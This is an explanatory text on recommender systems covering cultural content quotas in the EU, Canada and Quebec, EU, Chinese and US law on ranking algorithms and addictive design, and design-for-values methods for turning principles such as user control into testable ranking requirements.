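Governments have protected local culture for decades with broadcasting quotas and subsidies. In 2005, UNESCO's member states adopted the international basis for such policies, the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions. It affirms that states have a sovereign right to protect and promote diverse cultural expressions on their territory, and treats films, books and songs as expressions of identity as well as goods for sale. It doesn't change its parties' obligations under other treaties, including trade agreements. The United States voted against the convention and never joined.

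The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires video-on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to give them prominence. Services with small audiences or low turnover are exempt, and the rule doesn't cover music streaming.

The 30% share is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of what people see. Suppose three titles in a row of ten are European and the recommender puts them in the last three places. With the position weights that Singh and Joachims used, those titles get about 20% of the row's exposure. If the recommender drops them from the row, they get none, and the catalogue still complies. The directive's prominence requirement is supposed to deal with this, but it sets no figure. Its suggested methods include a section for European works, a way to search for them, and a share of the titles in banners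 and campaigns.

A catalogue can also meet its quota of European works without becoming very diverse. British works still count as European after Brexit, so a service in Slovenia could fill much of its quota with English-language drama.

Canada's rules deal more directly with discoverability, or how easily users come across a kind of work. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes* that the Online Streaming Act of 2023 requires streaming services to "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. The CRTC, the federal broadcasting regulator, must decide what this means in practice. It cannot legally require a service to use a particular algorithm or source code, so it has to specify results and let the companies decide how to achieve them.

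On 21 May 2026 the CRTC set out the first phases of a discoverability framework for Canadian and Indigenous content, according to Blakes' *CRTC establishes new frameworks for discoverability and Canadian programming expenditures*. The framework still lacks details. Trade talks between Canada and the United States broke down in August, partly because of these rules. Karadeglija (2026), in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*, reported on 26 August that the regulator would go ahead anyway but was still finalising the dates of its proceedings.

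The CRTC had also tripled the amount streaming services must contribute to Canadian productions, and in June the government said it would tell the regulator to review that decision, according to CBC's *Ottawa calls for review of CRTC decision on streamers’ Cancon contributions* (2026). A subsidy can pay for a film in Cree, but hardly anyone will watch it if the recommender never shows it.

Quebec has its own law, Bill 109, which its legislature adopted unanimously in December 2025. When presenting the bill, the culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, said that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes" (BNN Bloomberg, *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content*, 2025). The law covers music and video platforms and the makers of smart televisions and connected devices, according to Blakes' *Bill 109 Passes*. *Québec introduces Bill 109 on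 discoverability of French-language content on digital platforms* reports that the bill as introduced also added to Quebec's human rights charter a right to discover and access original French-language culture.

Bill 109 was not yet in force in late August 2026 because the government still had to create an oversight office and write the regulations. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor and critic of the bill, says in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online* that the regulations may set rules on the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of works originally in French. He argues that the bill is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter. If it takes effect, he expects a court challenge supported by the federal government.

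Geist also argues that a required proportion amounts to a quota, and that services may meet it by cutting back on English-language works. Suppose a service has 10,000 titles, 1,000 of them in French, and the government requires 20% to be French. The service could license 1,250 more French titles or delete 5,000 others. Deleting is cheaper, but it leaves viewers with the same French titles and far fewer of everything else. A rule about promotion avoids this problem because a service can't meet it by shrinking its catalogue, but a regulator would need data from inside the service to check compliance.

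### Who chooses the culture?

All of these measures require somebody to decide which works deserve more attention. In France, Netflix, Disney+ and Prime Video have gone to court over a rule that reserves 20% of their compulsory investment for animation, documentaries and live shows. Paoli-Lebailly (2026), in *France*, quotes a Netflix executive complaining that the new rules steer its offer "without taking into account public expectations". Netflix has money at stake, but the complaint has some force. Viewers didn't ask for more documentaries, and officials who think viewers should have them may be imposing their own taste.

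Who benefits also depends on the choice of category. A quota for works in French could be filled largely by films from Paris, which would do little for a director in Montreal and nothing for a singer who performs in Inuktitut. A quota for national culture can leave out a country's minorities, and a government that controls the definition can use it against them. Milano and colleagues' worry about governments misusing ethical filters applies here too.

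Supporters of cultural policy reply that engagement ranking also determines which culture gets attention. Vrijenhoek and colleagues observe that most current recommenders follow the liberal model of democracy "inadvertently". Companies adopted the model by building systems to match personal preferences, without first debating what citizens need. As the example of the Galician listeners showed, this can disadvantage a small culture even when a service is designed only to match tastes accurately.

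There is no neutral ranking to protect from interference, as the reply says, but that doesn't mean a government should choose the ranking. A platform's influence on culture is mostly a side effect that no one has to defend, whereas legislators have to argue openly for a quota and voters can replace them. On the other hand, a listener who dislikes one service's recommendations can try another, while a national rule applies to every service.

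The editors Ferraro and colleagues describe are a third possibility because they answer to people who know the work, not to a ministry or a sales team. But somebody has to appoint them and decide which community they answer to. Flamenco purists and flamenco-pop fans would choose very different songs, and the more vocal group might end up controlling the selection.

The objection is weaker against modest rules than against ambitious ones. Requiring a service to let people search for songs by language, or to include a few Galician songs when someone asks for folk music, widens what listeners can find and leaves the choice to them. Requiring that 20% of everything listeners play be in Galician would override that choice. Rules that put unrequested songs into a feed fall between the two. If the service labels those songs as cultural promotion and lets people turn them off, a listener who isn't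 interested loses a few seconds, and someone like Uxía, who had stopped looking for Galician music, can find out whether she still likes it.

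## What does the law require of recommender systems?

The most detailed laws on recommender systems are European. Online platforms in the EU must explain how they rank what users see. The largest must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and look for harm their systems might cause. China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022. In the United States, most of the law on recommender systems has come from state legislatures and courts.

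The table shows the main EU rules as they stand in December 2026. The last two are proposals, and neither binds anyone yet.

| Law | Status | Whom it binds | Main duties for recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 25, 27 and 28 | In force | Online platforms, except most small firms | Disclose the main ranking criteria; avoid manipulative interfaces; protect minors |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 38 | In force | Very large online platforms | Assess and reduce systemic risks; offer a feed without profiling |
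| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Avoid harmful manipulation |
| KIDS Act | Proposed September 2026 | Social networks, video sites, games, app stores and chatbots | Remove addictive design and profiling-based feeds for minors |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed November 2026 | Any business that targets EU consumers | Let users switch off addictive features |

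### What platforms must disclose

The main law in force is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). It covers online platforms, meaning services that store users' material and show it to the public, such as social networks, video sites and marketplaces. A film service that licenses every title itself falls outside this definition, even if its recommendations strongly affect what people watch.

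Article 27 requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions. These must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform could probably comply by writing that it considers likes, replies and viewing time, and that replies matter most because they show that a post has started a conversation. The article doesn't require numbers, so a reader of those terms wouldn't learn how many likes a reply is worth, or notice when the platform changed the weights, as X has done.

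### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies only to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option for each recommender that is "not based on profiling". EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. In a complaint against YouTube, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) says that data about a user's online behaviour must not determine what appears in the non-profiled feed or in what order.

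Under Article 27, users must be able to switch between the available options at any time, from the part of the site where the ranked items appear. Guidelines from the EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, add that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards profiling. While someone uses a feed that isn't based on profiling, the platform should not keep collecting their personal data for profiling.

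BPCC, the British-Polish chamber of commerce, points out that the platform chooses the alternative to the personalised feed. It could show the newest posts from accounts the user follows, or whatever is most popular in the country. Showing what is most popular would be lawful, but it would serve Uxía, the Galician speaker, worse than the personalised feed did, because songs in a minority language seldom top a national chart. A chronological feed would still show posts from accounts that the algorithm led someone to follow, so switching to it may not undo the algorithm's influence.

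In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to exempt it from duties including the one in Article 38. The court dismissed the case.

Data protection law may also apply to a single recommendation. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The European Data Protection Board says it can't rule out that showing someone particular content is such a decision, notably where the consequences are serious. The restriction might cover a job site that never shows a qualified woman the best-paid posts, but it is unlikely to cover a bad film suggestion.

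### Manipulative interfaces and minors

Article 25 bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This is close to the process test for preference change, but the article has a large exception for practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

Much therefore depends on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general consumer law from 2005. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that this directive already prohibits interfaces that use data and behavioural weaknesses to keep people on a service for longer, either as undue influence or under its general fairness test. According to the law firm Freshfields, however, the Commission found in its review of consumer law that existing rules were not clear or effective enough against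 designs that induce digital addiction. Even if the directive does prohibit such designs, a regulator would have to make the case against each company separately.

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also forbids showing them advertisements based on profiling. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the first requirement. They recommend, among other things, adapting recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content and turning off features that can contribute to excessive use by default. The guidelines aren't binding, so a platform may choose other measures.

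### Systemic risk

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes. Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing the ranking.

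The list of rights includes privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and several others, but not freedom of thought or linguistic diversity, although both appear in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The list isn't exhaustive, so an assessor could include them, but a platform that says little about either will be harder to fault than one that ignores privacy. Recital 94, part of the act's preamble, says that large platforms should adjust their recommenders where necessary to reduce biases that lead to discrimination against people in vulnerable situations. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no duty by itself.

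In *Addictive design on online platforms*, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note that the phrase "addictive design" appears nowhere in the act. The Commission relies instead on Articles 25 and 34, as in its case against TikTok. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's 2025 turnover at over €30 billion, so the maximum fine would be over €1.8 billion.

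This approach allows a law written in 2022 to cover a feature invented in 2026. But the platform makes the first judgement about its own risks, and the Commission may take years to challenge it. Civil-society groups complain that some published assessments make claims without supporting data. Independent auditors must check compliance, and approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. That data could help answer the long-term questions that seven-week experiments can't, provided the platform has recorded what a study needs.

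### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers from data how to generate recommendations, so it covers most modern recommenders. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies only when several conditions are met together. The case of Ruth, the casual listener who became a devoted fan, might meet them if the site had learned that she can't stop watching when lonely, sent her concert clips at those moments, and led her to spend her rent on tickets.

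1. The system must use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Timing the clips to Ruth's loneliness is a plausible candidate, since she doesn't know why they arrive when they do.
2. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. An effect is enough, and Ruth's spending has certainly changed.
3. It must do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The site's lawyers would reply that Ruth knew what the tickets cost.
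4. The person must, as a result, take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. Someone would have to show that Ruth would have kept her rent money with an ordinary feed.
5. This must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. Eviction would surely count, but one sleepless night probably wouldn't.

The third and fourth conditions are the hardest to prove from outside, because the evidence is in the platform's records and in Ruth's head.

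In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed definitions for the vague terms, working from a draft that the European Parliament had adopted that June. They favour defining a subliminal technique broadly, as an attempt to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. Many feeds would meet that definition. A regulator would then have to ask whether the technique significantly reduces people's capacity to act on their own values.

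Franklin and his co-authors call a system "purposefully manipulative" if it has an incentive to change people, behaves as if it were planning to, and does so covertly. The software in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which annoyed partisan users to get more clicks later, clearly had the incentive. Its users also couldn't see why the posts appeared. It is debatable whether the software planned anything, because the definition requires a system to predict that its action will bring about the outcome, and this one recorded only posts and clicks, not opinions.

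The paper's main criticism is that the ban covers behaviour but not preferences. A system might change what someone likes now but affect what they do only much later, so a regulator investigating in the meantime would see no distorted decision. Franklin and his co-authors wanted the law to prohibit distorting preferences as well, but legislators kept "behaviour" in the final text.

That text could cover some slow effects, since the preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. But it wouldn't help Uxía, because her music service used no trick and she didn't decide on any particular day to give up Galician songs. On the other hand, adding "preferences" would have left regulators with the designer's problem of estimating tastes and choosing a baseline, whereas a court can at least observe behaviour.

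A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Parliament's draft counted known or predicted personality traits as vulnerabilities, and Franklin and his co-authors wanted the ban to cover a person's whole psychological profile. The final text instead refers to age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. Ruth's loneliness, which the site inferred from her viewing, probably fits none of these categories.

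### The proposed KIDS Act

According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (the articles that create duties). The European Parliament and the member states must agree on each text before it becomes law, and they may change it substantially.

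The Commission presented the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the Act would turn some of the non-binding guidelines on minors into detailed obligations. Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, and rewards that they lose if they stay away. The proposal would also ban profiling-based feeds for minors, according to *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* (LaCasse).

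Under the planned EU KIDS Act, children under 13 could not have their own social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a limited account, set up by a parent and capped at an hour a day, and from 15 they could open one themselves. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit would apply to services with certain features, for example those that use profiling to recommend items, suggest content from beyond the accounts someone follows, or encourage heavy use. Every widely used platform now does at least one of these things, but a service that simply shows posts in chronological order might escape the limit.

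Dreyer also explains why the Commission regulates design rather than content. Countries have traditionally decided what children may see through their own cultural policies, while the EU can regulate the features of a product sold across its single market.

Platforms would have to treat every user as a minor until they had established that the user was over 18. This could also protect adults who declined an age check, because they would get the feed without profiling or endless scrolling. But adults who wanted the standard version would have to give up some privacy. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European Consumer Organisation, wants better protection for children but warns that age verification is "not a silver bullet" and raises data protection problems of its own. Teenagers would also lose the kind of suggestion that helped Ellie House understand herself.

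Very large platforms would have to show that their services are safe by design, whereas at present the Commission has to show that a platform's own measures are inadequate. Platforms would also have to file compliance plans and let independent auditors examine new products. The Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days and could impose fines of up to 6% of turnover.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

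The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it would cover any trader targeting EU consumers, wherever the trader is based. It would therefore cover film and music streaming services, even if they store no user uploads.

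Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces in nearly the same words as Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to all traders and omit the exception for practices that consumer law covers. Ten specific tricks, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make someone reverse a choice, would always be unlawful. Article 3 would establish that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects and which most people would associate only with purchases. Ruth's decision to watch her thirty-ninth clip would therefore count, although she paid nothing.

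The proposal would require services to let people disable addictive features, meaning those that are designed, or can reasonably be expected, to encourage compulsive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among them.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves against techniques that companies design and test to hold their attention. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly over concerns that it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to blame the law.

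Several members of the European Parliament agree with her. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the Social Democrats want recommendations to be non-personalised by default and addictive features to be available only to users who ask for them. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many consumers want these features and said, "For adults, we want choice and transparency."

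Evidence on how people use controls mostly supports the critics. So few people change recommender settings that a switch in a menu would probably have little effect. But most people in Allcott's experiment accepted binding limits on their screen time, perhaps because of how the researchers presented the choice. A service that asked every user once, in neutral words, whether to keep autoplay might get much closer to what people want than one that turned it on or off by default.

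Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred such features to be opt-in. The figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and respondents chose to take part, so it is weak evidence of what consumers in general prefer.

### What the proposal leaves unclear

It is uncertain whether offering an off switch protects a feature from the bans. An autoplay feature might have a switch and still be manipulative enough to break Article 10. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to state that offering the switch is no defence.

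It is also unclear what the switch would cover. Her examples don't include the ranking itself. If the duty covers only the kinds of features she lists, Ruth could turn off autoplay and still get a list of clips from a model trained to keep her watching. If it includes ranking, someone has to decide when a good recommendation becomes an addictive one, since both make people want to continue.

Lawyers interpret the new rule on vulnerable consumers differently. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome it because it recognises that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the rule's wording, quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".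 Bereavement would probably qualify, but a lonely evening might not, even though a recommender could exploit either.

The rules on targeted advertising have a similar gap. They would bar advertisers from using profiling to target known minors, or from using especially sensitive data such as health records. The Commission's preferred option had also included a ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 contains no such ban. The rule would apply if an advertiser inferred that a fourteen-year-old felt useless and timed an advertisement accordingly, but it might not protect a twenty-year-old unless the inference about mood counted as health data.

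Sibony and colleagues support the Commission's power to update the list of banned practices but think it should cover the whole list, not just digital tricks. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog questions whether this power is constitutional, because only the legislature may decide the essential elements of an EU law, and a new outright ban might be one.

Laws based on consent face a deeper difficulty with children. Verfassungsblog's *Specifying a Fourth Integrity* (2026), which appeared before either proposal, argues that a child can't meaningfully consent to a design that shapes the faculties she would later use to consent. This is a more acute form of the problem of the later self's approval, and a reason to give children fixed protections instead of a setting to switch on or off.

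### China's rules

China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations took effect in March 2022. They apply to companies of any size that use recommendation algorithms to provide internet services in mainland China. Companies must tell users that they use such algorithms and publish their basic principles, purposes and main workings.

Users must be able to turn personalised recommendations off, or choose an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics. They must also be able to select or delete the tags the system has attached to them. Nadia, whose shop inferred from her purchases that she had diabetes, could in principle find that tag and remove it. The EU's disclosure rules for recommenders don't require such a tool.

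The provisions also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they specifically bar services from using algorithms to induce internet addiction in minors. The EU has only proposed rules that address addiction this explicitly. Other articles in the provisions protect older people from fraud, delivery workers from unreasonable algorithmic scheduling, and customers from being charged higher prices based on their habits.

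But the same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to show approved kinds of content prominently on home pages and trending lists. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules therefore give the state influence over how content is ranked, as well as protecting users from companies. The fines in the provisions are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), although other Chinese laws carry heavier penalties.

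### State laws and free speech in the United States

New York and California passed laws in 2024 restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. The laws define an addictive feed broadly as one that selects or ranks material using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. Platforms need a parent's consent to show these feeds to anyone under 18. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. California's law is due to require companies to determine users' ages from January 2027. Until then, companies have duties only towards users they know to be minors.

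NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law under the First Amendment. The dispute depends on whether ranking is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the Court expressly did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond solely to how users behave online.

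That reservation matters for engagement ranking because a platform weakens its claim to be expressing anything when it insists that its feed merely gives people what they click on. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's restriction on feeds as a whole, partly because some personalised feeds may be expressive while others may not. A platform could still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to its own feed. The court did block a provision on hiding the number of likes.

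### Section 230 and the March 2026 verdict

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts disagree about whether it also protects recommendations of those posts. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge" to her. A federal appeals court allowed part of her mother's case to proceed, reasoning that if curation is the platform's own speech, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Section 230 doesn't cover it. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in 2025, in a case about Facebook's ranking of racist content. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

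Platforms seem to take inconsistent positions, claiming their rankings as their own speech in one court and disclaiming responsibility for them in another. Their defenders reply that the positions are consistent, because choosing which of other people's words to print is what a publisher does, and Section 230 protects platforms from liability as publishers.

Plaintiffs can partly avoid this dispute by suing over the product's design rather than any particular post. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded US$6 million. TikTok had settled before the trial. According to Negreiro and Anaç, this was the first US jury to find major social media companies liable for this reason.

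The jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, although it has been called a precedent. Its main effect is on what companies expect later cases to cost. Six million dollars is trivial to Meta, but a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. On appeal, the central question would be whether a court can separate the harm caused by endless scrolling from the harm caused by the videos people scrolled through. If it can't, Section 230 could defeat the claim.

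### Ethical demands that these laws don't meet

- A platform doesn't have to find out whether its users endorse what its recommendations have done to their tastes, or compare their preferences before and after it releases a new ranking. Slow change without a manipulative technique or serious harm is lawful.
- Users have no right to a feed that puts their stated wishes ahead of their clicks. China's rules let them delete tags, and the EU's guidelines on minors recommend giving priority to what young users explicitly ask for, but a platform may still decide that the clicks of an adult who wants less gossip count for more.
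- EU law requires a fuller explanation of an advertisement than of a recommendation. Someone can ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement, but for an ordinary post the platform need only publish its general criteria.
- Musicians, sellers and other providers have no general right to a fair share of exposure. The EU's Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, which does nothing for a folk singer who competes with a star. Rules on local works help some providers in some countries.
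- People with minority tastes aren't entitled to recommendations as good as everyone else's. Discrimination law may help if the difference follows ethnicity or language, but it sets no standard of accuracy.
- Neither users nor providers get a vote on the value model. The preamble to the Digital Services Act encourages large platforms to involve their representatives in assessing risks, and a platform can listen to them and change nothing.

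## How does a principle become a development guideline?

A principle such as "respect users' autonomy" has to be turned into instructions specific enough for engineers to program and test. Philosophers and engineers have developed methods for doing this, called design for values, and two research institutes have written guidelines specifically for recommenders. A company that uses these methods still has to make its own judgements and state them openly.

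### The values hierarchy

The best-known tool is the values hierarchy, which *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes as having three levels. Values are the most general statements of what is worth pursuing, such as beauty in architecture. Norms state what pursuing a value means in a particular setting, for instance that a building should follow the classical tradition. Design requirements state what the product must have or do.

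A designer can work down the hierarchy, asking what a value requires, or up it, asking "For the sake of what?" about each requirement. Working upwards is useful for recommenders that already exist. A team that asks this about autoplay may find that it exists to increase viewing time, although no document lists viewing time as a value.

Before turning a value into guidelines, the designer has to decide what the value means. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it soon. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users choose who sees what. If it means that information should go only where people consider it appropriate, the app should let a doctor, but not an employer, see the data. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) make the same point about social media in *Design for values and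 conceptual engineering*, where designing for democracy leads to different software depending on the designer's idea of democracy.

A value does not logically entail one set of requirements. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming-technology project IoF2020, derives requirements to show users all their options, with the pros and cons of each, from the value of autonomy. Those requirements would suit a farmer choosing a sensor, but few people would want to see a list of pros and cons before every video.

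### The "not interested" button

Suppose a video site wants its users to control what shapes their tastes. The table shows how that value becomes a release test, which a new version of the ranking must pass before launch.

| Step | Content | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Users should control what shapes their tastes | What control means, and how much it matters compared with discovery |
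| Norm | A stated wish outranks a click | How long a wish lasts |
| Requirement | After a user presses "not interested", that topic must become rarer | What counts as the topic |
| Measure | The topic's share of the next 200 items, compared with a control group | Who labels the items, and who is in the control group |
| Release test | The share must be at least 50% lower | Why 50% |

The norm is open to challenge. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray argues that engagement ranking isn't always bad for users, since someone who returns to a product for months probably benefits from it. Pressing a button takes half a second and may only express irritation with one video. A more defensible norm might be for the site to put the user's stated wish ahead of their clicks until they withdraw it, and to ask again after three months.

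The requirement depends on what the user was rejecting. Someone who presses the button under a video about a footballer's divorce may be tired of that player, of football, of celebrity gossip or of the channel. The site can pass the test while changing almost nothing if it chooses the narrowest reading, but the widest reading would remove football from a football fan's recommendations.

The measure needs a control group because interest in a topic can fade by itself. The site could randomly select some of the people who press the button and delay acting on their request until they have seen 200 more items. The reduction caused by the button is then

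$$
R = 1-\frac{s_{\text{button}}}{s_{\text{control}}}
$$

where each $s$ is the topic's average share of those 200 items. Suppose gossip made up 30 of every 200 items before anyone pressed. Afterwards it makes up 24 in the control group and 9 among people whose request took effect. The reduction is 1 − 9/24, or 62.5%, so the new version passes. Comparing the 9 with the original 30 would give 70%, and by that method a button connected to nothing would appear to cut gossip by 20%.

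The control group raises a moral problem because the site ignores those users' requests, which the norm forbids. The problem is small on a short-video app, where people get through 200 items in about half an hour. On a film service, 200 viewings could take years, so the site would have to count titles displayed instead.

An average can also hide failures, since the result would still be 62.5% if the button worked perfectly for five users in eight and did nothing for the other three. The site could add a limit on how many users still see 20 or more gossip items. It should also report separately on people who press the button and then keep clicking on gossip. The norm matters most for them, because an ordinary engagement ranking would eventually show less gossip to anyone who stopped clicking on it.

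The 50% threshold can't be derived from the value. The site could ask users how large a reduction would honour their request, but it would still have to decide whether to satisfy the average user or nearly everyone.

Van de Poel recommends testing a product in unexpected as well as proper use, and monitoring it after release. For a recommender, unexpected use might mean a shared account on which a child removes a parent's news. Monitoring could reveal something like the rebound effect, in which people use an energy-saving appliance more because it is cheaper to run. If gossip falls from 12% to 6% of a user's feed, and she enjoys the feed so much that she watches twice as long, she sees as much gossip as before.

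### IEEE 7000

In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that sets technical standards, published a formal version of this kind of process called IEEE 7000. A team using the standard describes how people will use a system and whom it will affect, collects the values at stake, and ranks them. The team then writes "ethical value requirements" and translates them into technical ones. It records the values in a register so that others can trace a feature back to the reason for it.

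To find the values, the team asks questions drawn from several ethical theories. For the video site, they could ask what happens if a billion people use the feed every day (utilitarianism), how the feed affects people's patience or curiosity (virtue ethics), and whether the site may ever ignore an explicit request (duty ethics). *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, which supports using more than one.

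IEEE 7000 regulates the process and leaves the content to the organisation. Two video sites could both follow it, yet one could rank users' wishes above their clicks and the other could do the opposite, so it matters a great deal who takes part. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a workshop with van de Poel, notes that inviting every interest group to set the values takes a lot of work. A smaller group can set them instead if it records each translation properly, and one participant suggested keeping the record online as a living document.

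### Weights and constraints

The simplest way to meet the "not interested" requirement is to change the value model. The site could subtract 2 points from any item on a topic the user has declined. A gossip video that would have scored 4.1 now scores 2.1, but it still ranks above a local news report that scores 1.9. A larger penalty would push this video below the report, but a more engaging gossip video could still rank above it.

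A constraint is stricter, because the site could allow at most 12 gossip items in every 200, however high the others score. This guarantees the result as long as the labels are right, and it comes closer to what "outranks" means. But the site would drop the thirteenth item even if it reported the death of the user's favourite singer. A designer could combine the two, using a penalty for ordinary items and a cap in case the penalty lets too many through.

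### Survey signals

Most users never press the button, so the site also needs another way to learn what they want. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms can survey a fraction of users about a fraction of items, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The value model can then include the chance that a user would call a video worth their time, as well as the chance that they will watch it. *Better Feeds* cites research in which combining survey and engagement signals made users more satisfied.

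Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that platforms often use surveys to gauge general sentiment without feeding the answers into the ranking. Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" and uses the results to evaluate new models before launch. The dating app Hinge asks people how their dates went, which it can't learn from their swipes.

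### Re-ranking by chosen values

Users can also set broader aims for a feed. This was the method in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, the 2025 study in which people ranked their feeds by values they had picked. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, the user sets a weight for each, and the software sorts the posts by

$$
S(i) = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(i)
$$

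where $v_k(i)$ is the rating of post $i$ on value $k$ and $w_k$ is the user's weight. Suppose someone gives learning a weight of 2, kindness 1 and status −1, and the model rates posts from 0 to 3. A video about mending a neighbour's bicycle, rated 3 for learning and 1 for kindness, scores 7. A tour of a celebrity's garage, rated 3 for status and 0 for the others, scores −3.

Much gossip would rank lower, even though the user hasn't mentioned it. But the designer chooses which values appear on the list, and the language model's output determines what counts as kindness.

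### Ranking by agreement across divides

Other methods serve society's interests as well as the user's. Bridging-based ranking rewards items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users rate two posts. The first gets approval from 90 on the left and 20 on the right, and the second from 50 on each side. Ranking by total approvals puts the first post ahead, by 110 to 100. A bridging system might instead score each post by its approval rate in the less favourable group, which puts the second ahead, by 50% to 20%.

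Moehring and colleagues say that real deployments are still limited, mostly to the "Community Notes" that some platforms attach to disputed posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives two smaller examples. Sparkable, a non-profit network, favours posts that get high ratings from people who have a history of disagreeing with each other. Dailymotion, a video site, has added videos with a strong or opposing opinion on subjects the user already follows, which exposes people to disagreement but doesn't select for anything they might agree on.

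Bridging suits a feed meant to reduce hostility, but it could also hide a minority's justified complaint that most people would rather not hear. Someone also has to decide which divides to bridge.

### Designing controls and explanations

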